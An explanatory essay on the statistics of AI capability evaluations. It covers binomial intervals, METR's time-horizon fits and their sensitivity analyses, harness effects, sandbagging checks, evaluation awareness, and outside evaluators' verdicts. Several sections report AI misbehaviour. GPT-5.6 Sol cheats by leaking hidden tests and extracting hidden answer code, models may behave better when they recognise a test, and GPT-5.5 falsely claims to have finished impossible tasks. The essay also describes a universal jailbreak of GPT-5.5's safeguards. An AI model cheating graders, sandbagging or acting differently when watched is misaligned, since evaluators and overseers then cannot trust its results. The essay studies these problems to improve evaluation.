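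HiBayES (Luettgau et al.) advises treating two models as performing equivalently if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, which looks wrong. With flat priors, 50 passes out of 100 gives an interval of about 40% to 60%, and 5 out of 10 gives about 23% to 77%. The first interval lies inside the second only because ten tasks provide so little information, and the second model's true pass rate could easily be 30% or 70%. To show equivalence, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

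*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package for small evaluations that uses conventional, non-Bayesian intervals. Its developers acknowledge that Bayesian methods are appealing for small samples. They did not test whether people take well-made intervals into account when making decisions.

### Three successes in ten, and six in ten

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. The Decoder presented the two figures together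 in a passage on the model's "biggest gains".

The success rate doubled from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, but the formula for the standard error is unreliable with only ten attempts. The evaluator can instead calculate an exact 95% interval from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. The interval contains every true success rate for which a result at least as high as the observed one and a result at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. The interval is 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10.

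Fisher's exact test assesses the difference between the checkpoints directly. Together, they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, those nine successes would be divided between them at random, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when that probability is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, UK AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts by each checkpoint.

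The improvement may still be real. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never completed it. That difference would not be significant either, even if the older checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, but it points the same way. UK AISI also reports the average number of the 32 steps that each model completes (22 for the older checkpoint). This average gives more information from ten expensive attempts than a pass rate, which doesn't distinguish a failure at step 31 from one at step 2.

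All ten attempts were also on the same network, so the interval from 26% to 88% applies only to that network. More attempts there would not show how the model would do on another. UK AISI estimates time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) from its larger collection of short cyber tasks. For these estimates, it resamples both the tasks and the attempts, so its margins of error reflect variation in both.

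### No successes in 20 attempts

For a model that fails every time, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The useful question is how high the true success rate could be. With a true rate *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, assuming that the attempts are independent. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

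The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% one-sided confidence, that the true rate is below about 14%. For larger tests, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. To bring the limit below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success.

A 14% success rate can be serious if an attacker can try again, because ten independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. A report that the model "failed to complete the attack" after 20 attempts should therefore give the number of attempts and the upper limit on the success rate.

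### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The same difficulty arose in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

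The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

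The main result can thus be described as "no significant difference" but not as "no effect", because the trial was too small to rule out an effect on so rare an outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both turned out far lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

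The researchers also combined all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. It gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) For the whole sequence of tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. These results favor a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

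Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. The interval for the main result allows a rise from 6.6% to 17%, so their conclusion is somewhat too strong unless a rise of that size would count as insubstantial. They do warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since models and users have both been improving. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, a new trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

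## When the result depends on the analyst's choices

A larger trial reduces sampling error, but the analyst still has to decide which attempts count as successes and which curve to fit to the results. Rerunning the analysis with other defensible choices is called a sensitivity analysis.

The fullest example in AI evaluation is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the estimates and links to the data and code, so outsiders can rerun the analysis with their own assumptions.

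### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most of the published estimates use Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. When a task has no reliable human times, METR estimates its length.

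Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR assumes that the chance of success *p* falls as the task length *t* grows, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one-half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's results most probable. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate the estimate. The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same two numbers:

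$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For 80%, the bracket is 1/4. Anyone who knows a model's 50% and 80% horizons can therefore work back to the slope. METR's chart gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(16/3.1)} \approx 0.84.$$

Multiplying by ln 2 gives 0.59, the drop in the log-odds of success each time the task length doubles. The model's predicted success rate is 64% on eight-hour tasks, 50% at 16 hours and 36% at 32 hours.

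But 16 hours was only a lower bound on the 50% horizon. If the true value were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the slope would be 0.41 per doubling. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as four hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would make the slope 0.69 per doubling.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. When METR looked at tasks close in length to GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed about a third of them and always failed another third.

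### The alternatives METR tried

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. The code included a regularization penalty on steep slopes, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve starts high, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

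Later that month, METR followed the correction with a set of checks for other possible distortions in the estimates. Most of the checks were on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours.

The logistic curve was a weak point because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which AI models sometimes fail. A failure on a task where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily in the fit as a failure on a task with even odds, so the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. To show the effect, METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

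METR then tried 11 alternatives to its curve:

- Three kept the logistic shape. One gave all AI models the same slope, another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and the third combined that cap with an allowance for repeated attempts at a task tending to succeed or fail together.
- Two replaced the logistic shape, one with a Cauchy curve, which allows many more surprises at both ends, and the other with a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times.
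- Two fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which reduces the influence of surprising failures.
- Four assumed no particular formula. They were a local regression, a smooth curve that could only fall, a stepwise fit with the same restriction, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

Across these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The curve with one slope for all models did best and puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published figure.

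The choice of tasks mattered more for this model. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10% when METR left the public tasks out, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a few machine-learning optimization tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that the estimate fell so much because a few long tasks can have a large effect on it.

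The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded task lengths are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

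METR also tried SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adding more random noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extending that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR put little weight on the exact number, since doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%.

The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours, under combinations of several of these choices. METR published the adjusted values with their percentage changes, and most of the unadjusted values can be calculated from these.

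| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's method) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

METR concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside its confidence interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Any single change in the table keeps the estimate inside that interval, but the changes in the last column together bring it down to the interval's lower edge. The interval extends much further above 12 hours than below, so a reader who saw only the interval would not learn that nearly all the alternatives lower the estimate.

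All four rows use the same suite, so they could agree after the noise adjustment and still share its biases, just as 50 runs of one weather model can share that model's errors. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The confidence interval accounts for this because METR calculates it by resampling task families, tasks and attempts.

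### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

Outside analysts have mostly confirmed that individual time horizons are imprecise, but the growth rate is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3.

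If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. For example, if METR had the short tasks right but recorded the long ones at twice their true length, recent models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks, would appear to have gained an extra doubling.

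One of METR's main authors on the original paper acknowledged this possibility in a later post on the method's limits. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human completion times, and if the estimates are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The published data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

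They also disagree about whether to count failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of the human times. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them more than six, and ErnestScribbler found that counting such attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The METR author had already conceded that counting failures would lengthen the estimated task times, but defended leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The dispute matters because counting failures raises the horizons, while most of METR's own alternatives lower them.

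*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses a flexible curve instead of assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In data on 26 AI models, difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The METR author had recommended this kind of curve for anyone with enough tasks to support it.

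Fithian's result casts some doubt on the early part of the trend. According to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the best horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly across the flat stretch. Fithian's result can't explain the growth since then, from 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in only 14 months, because longer tasks in that range really are harder for AI.

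Estimates of recent growth are more sensitive to which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed from 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Other critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that the result is good evidence about useful work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR's own paper lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, a computer can score all of them, and none involves working with anyone else. METR adds that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. The METR author replied to the criticism about the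 selection of people that the choices were reasonable judgment calls and that consistency mattered most. This reply is a better defense of the trend than of any single horizon.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar and that the suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. He is right that a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. But METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% figure. The problem is worse at higher success rates. Extending the Mythos Preview curve to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes, which nobody should use. METR's author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, since no model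 could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

Naam makes the strongest case that the benchmark misleads. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that follow METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark times people who don't know the project. Naam says experts might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

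He also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly, but that conclusion depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon from the same curves grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those measured. Still, an analyst could honestly use these data to show either fast or slow progress.

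### Measuring models beyond the old suite

By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because the suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

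The new evaluation includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them reportedly considered none useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

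These additions involve new choices. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, and if they are no more accurate than METR's earlier ones, a task labelled 100 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 25 and 400 hours. A task such as designing a useful evaluation also has no answer key, so the researchers have to judge what counts as useful, and stricter researchers would report a lower success rate for the same work. Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks, an appendix on how they estimated difficulty, and another with diagnostics for the time horizon. Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly as suites grew to include longer tasks.

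### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, one scoring decision changed a result more than all of METR's alternative curves had. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

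| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheats as failures makes sense because the model didn't do the work, and a customer who asked for working software would not have received it. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability.

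The opposite rule credits the model for getting past the grader. That takes some skill, and an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities may prefer to overestimate them. But finding the answer in hidden code doesn't show that the model could have worked it out itself.

Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions. It would work well if cheating were equally common on easy and hard tasks, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

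To see why the horizons differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. On a curve as steep as the one for Mythos Preview, raising the success rate from 30% to 70% at the same task length makes the horizon about seven times as long.

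The confidence intervals don't account for this, because each is calculated as if its own rule were correct. The interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other estimates. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR catching the cheats, because any it missed count as successes. The rate of cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions.

METR therefore considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusions may well be right, but they rest less on METR's own testing than a reader might expect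 from an outside evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reported changing none of its conclusions as a result.

The cheating was itself a finding. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

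### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can make as much difference as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works.

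Unlike the three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, both of these scores are valid, because they measure different things. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it suits comparisons between Astra and another company's model. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with good elicitation, which matters more in a safety assessment because an attacker can also build a better harness. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only of the higher score. Comparing that score with a rival's score on the standard harness would credit Astra with an advantage that came partly from its harness.

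### One number, several, a bound or none

A single headline number with a sensitivity table is enough when every defensible choice leads to the same decision, but not merely because the results of those choices stay inside the number's confidence interval. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above ten hours. METR's usual curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12.0 hours, while the curve that best predicted held-out results gives 8.4. The report should then open with the disagreement, because the choice of curve would determine whether the safeguards apply.

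When the choices answer different questions, as the two harnesses do, a report should give the result for each choice along with the question it answers. An average of 62.7% and 99.9% would not describe any test that anyone ran.

When a model is too capable for a test to measure fully, the evaluator can report a lower bound. A result of "at least 16 hours" is enough to show that the model has passed a ten-hour threshold, but not that it is below a 40-hour one. A developer who needs to show the latter must use harder tasks. Readers may mistake the bound for an estimate if it is plotted as an ordinary point on a chart.

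An evaluator should not give a headline number when the result varies widely with a choice that nobody can settle, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published all three horizons so that readers could see the problem, at the risk that somebody would quote the 270 hours without the warning. It might have been safer to lead with the counts of honest successes, failures and cheats at each task length, which don't depend on how cheats are scored, and put the horizons in an appendix. Either way, the report has to state what evidence, other than a headline number, supports its conclusions.

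Evaluators should choose their main method before they see the results. METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers have little reason to suspect that it chose the 11.3-hour estimate because the figure was reassuring. The sensitivity table should list every alternative the evaluators tried, including those that hardly changed the result. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the finding is robust or the evaluators left out alternatives that would have changed it.

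## Stating what was not tested and what remains unknown

A sensitivity table covers the choices evaluators tried. Evaluators also need to report what they did not try and whether it could change their conclusions. In a capability test, untried choices usually could change the conclusions, because the model may be able to do more than the test showed.

### Why a capability score is usually a lower bound

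Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail a task it can do because the evaluators gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon, or because it held back. For similar reasons, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the company's results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities."

The computing budget alone can have a large effect on evaluation results. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with increasing limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models could solve about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on these tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

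The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated 20-hour network attack, until it had at least 30 million tokens to use.

Evaluators can check for this by scoring a model at several budgets. METR (2026) considers the raw score good enough if it has stopped rising. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. On UK AISI's cyber tests in April 2026, GPT-5.5's performance was still improving at the institute's limits of 50 million tokens for short tasks and 100 million for simulated networks. The model completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, a result that should be quoted with the token limit.

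Safety training can also hide ability, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets no marks for it. OpenAI therefore scored GPT-5.5 twice on one biology test, counting every refusal as wrong the first time and as correct the second. The score the model would have got without refusing should lie between the two.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To look for this in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another of its models check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate errors, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by such a check. He thinks a better defense is to compare results on the dangerous tasks with results on harmless tasks that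 need similar skills, and to investigate any mismatch.

Some scores are too high, and a score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes are genuine. A model may have memorized the answers or cheated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that elicitation can overfit, meaning that evaluators tune their prompts so closely to one test that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the highest score that any version of the model reached during training. This is sensible caution in a safety assessment, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

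### Evidence that an ability is present or absent

One genuine success is enough to show that an ability is present. A claim that it is absent covers every setup that a user or attacker could put together, including those nobody tried. If *S* is the set of those setups, the two claims are

$$\text{present: } \exists s \in S \;\, \text{success}(s), \qquad \text{absent: } \forall s \in S \;\, \neg\,\text{success}(s).$$

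Evaluators try only a few members of *S*. To conclude from failed tests that a model can't do something, they have to assume that the model tried, that their tools and budget were at least as good as an attacker's, and that their tasks covered the ways the ability might be used. They also have to assume that the test worked. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that tests of AI agents depend on many pieces of software, any of which could have bugs. Concluding from a success that the model has the ability requires fewer assumptions, mainly that the model didn't cheat or remember the answer, and evaluators can often check those by reading the transcript.

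An invented case shows how much this matters. Before a test, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. Their harness is poor, so a model with the ability would pass only half the time. A model without it would pass 1% of the time, by luck or by cheating. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 11\%.$$

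If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 93%. With a better harness, on which a capable model would pass 95% of the time, a pass would raise that chance only slightly further, to 96%. A failure, however, would lower it to about 1%. Good elicitation therefore most helps a developer who hopes to report that an ability is absent.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI's tests would have caught a very large jump in capability if there had been one. He doesn't think they would reliably have caught an isolated dangerous skill or misbehavior that doesn't appear in everyday use.

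For some tests, developers can measure how well the test detects problems nobody anticipated. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to look for misbehavior by its coding agents. The monitor recognized about 98% of a small set of cases that staff had labelled serious. To imitate unanticipated misbehavior, OpenAI then removed each known category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases at some level, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. Staff mainly review cases rated serious or worse, so a clean record from this monitor is good evidence about familiar kinds of misbehavior but much weaker evidence about new ones.

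OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks goes further than its tests support. GPT-5.5 spent days at a time looking for flaws in browsers and other widely used software. It found promising leads but never built a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model "does not have the capability" described in its Critical threshold. The tests show only that GPT-5.5 did not build a complete working attack on the software OpenAI chose, in standard configurations, with the tools and budget it had.

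Developers can also run out of tests that a model fails. Lower scores alone would have let Anthropic rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but the model scored roughly at the cutoffs. Anthropic still ruled this out, based mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Some models mention this in their reasoning, which evaluators call verbalized awareness, but a model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. UK AISI compared three Anthropic models and published the results in the Opus 4.6 system card:

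| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognizes a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The second row, where guessing would score 50%, suggests that Opus 4.6 is the best of the three at spotting a test, although the first row alone would suggest that awareness had fallen. The last row is harder to interpret because UK AISI did not say how often the models mistook a real conversation for a test.

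Awareness matters because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. If it does so in a share *q* of the runs, the rate of misbehavior that evaluators observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = q\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{unaware}},$$

while the rate they usually want is *r*<sub>unaware</sub>. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 200 runs. If it took them all for real use, its true rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. If it recognized 160 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 40 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%. If it recognized all 200, the test puts no limit on its behavior in real use. Evaluators can't choose between these figures without knowing *q*, and counting how often the model mentions the test may badly underestimate it.

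Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that correspond to evaluation awareness. Some misbehavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, which suggests that ordinary tests make the model look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that considering whether a request is a test may be one way the model detects misuse, in which case it would also do so in real use. Mowshowitz notes that the method reduced what the model said about tests much more than its unspoken awareness of them, so the experiment could have missed part of the effect.

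In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists as one of the report's main claims that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment like Anthropic's. That claim becomes harder to defend as the model gets better at recognizing tests.

### Apollo Research's withheld verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception and sabotage, decided it could not give a verdict on Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before publishing the system card.

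The card includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but saw high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

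If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, that would have been true, but many readers would have taken it as an independent expert's approval. Its actual statement would have been more useful if it had given a number for "high" and described the missing experiments. UK AISI found verbalized awareness in only 2.3% of its own conversations with an early snapshot, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the test.

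In April, Apollo did give a verdict on GPT-5.5, although the model verbalized at least moderate awareness of being tested in 22.1% of samples. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than with earlier models. This comparison is easier to support than an absolute judgment if awareness affects all the models about equally, but GPT-5.5 mentioned tests more often than the older models did. Because Apollo published no awareness rate for Opus 4.6, readers can't tell whether it applied the same standard to both models. Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Test awareness casts less doubt on this finding if it normally makes a model behave better.

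*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's result as a footnote when it should have been an alarm. Anthropic did give the result its own section and said at the start of it that the testing was inconclusive. But in the card's abstract, Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 well aligned and doesn't mention that an outside evaluator had declined to judge it. The result should cause alarm about the state of the tests, since a withheld verdict isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. METR similarly withheld judgment in June, when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and endorsed none of them.

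### The unverified safeguards of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it relied on safeguards to keep the public from using the model's strongest cyber abilities. UK AISI tested the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats them across many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied and took experts six hours to develop.

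OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to its system card, "a configuration issue in the version provided" prevented UK AISI from verifying the final configuration. OpenAI added that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate external testing campaigns. Its internal review concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

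Press accounts of UK AISI's statement agree on the main facts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, according to the institute, a configuration issue kept it from verifying the final version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue in the "deployed version". That would be more serious, because a fault in the public product could affect users. OpenAI's wording suggests that the fault was only in the copy it gave the testers.

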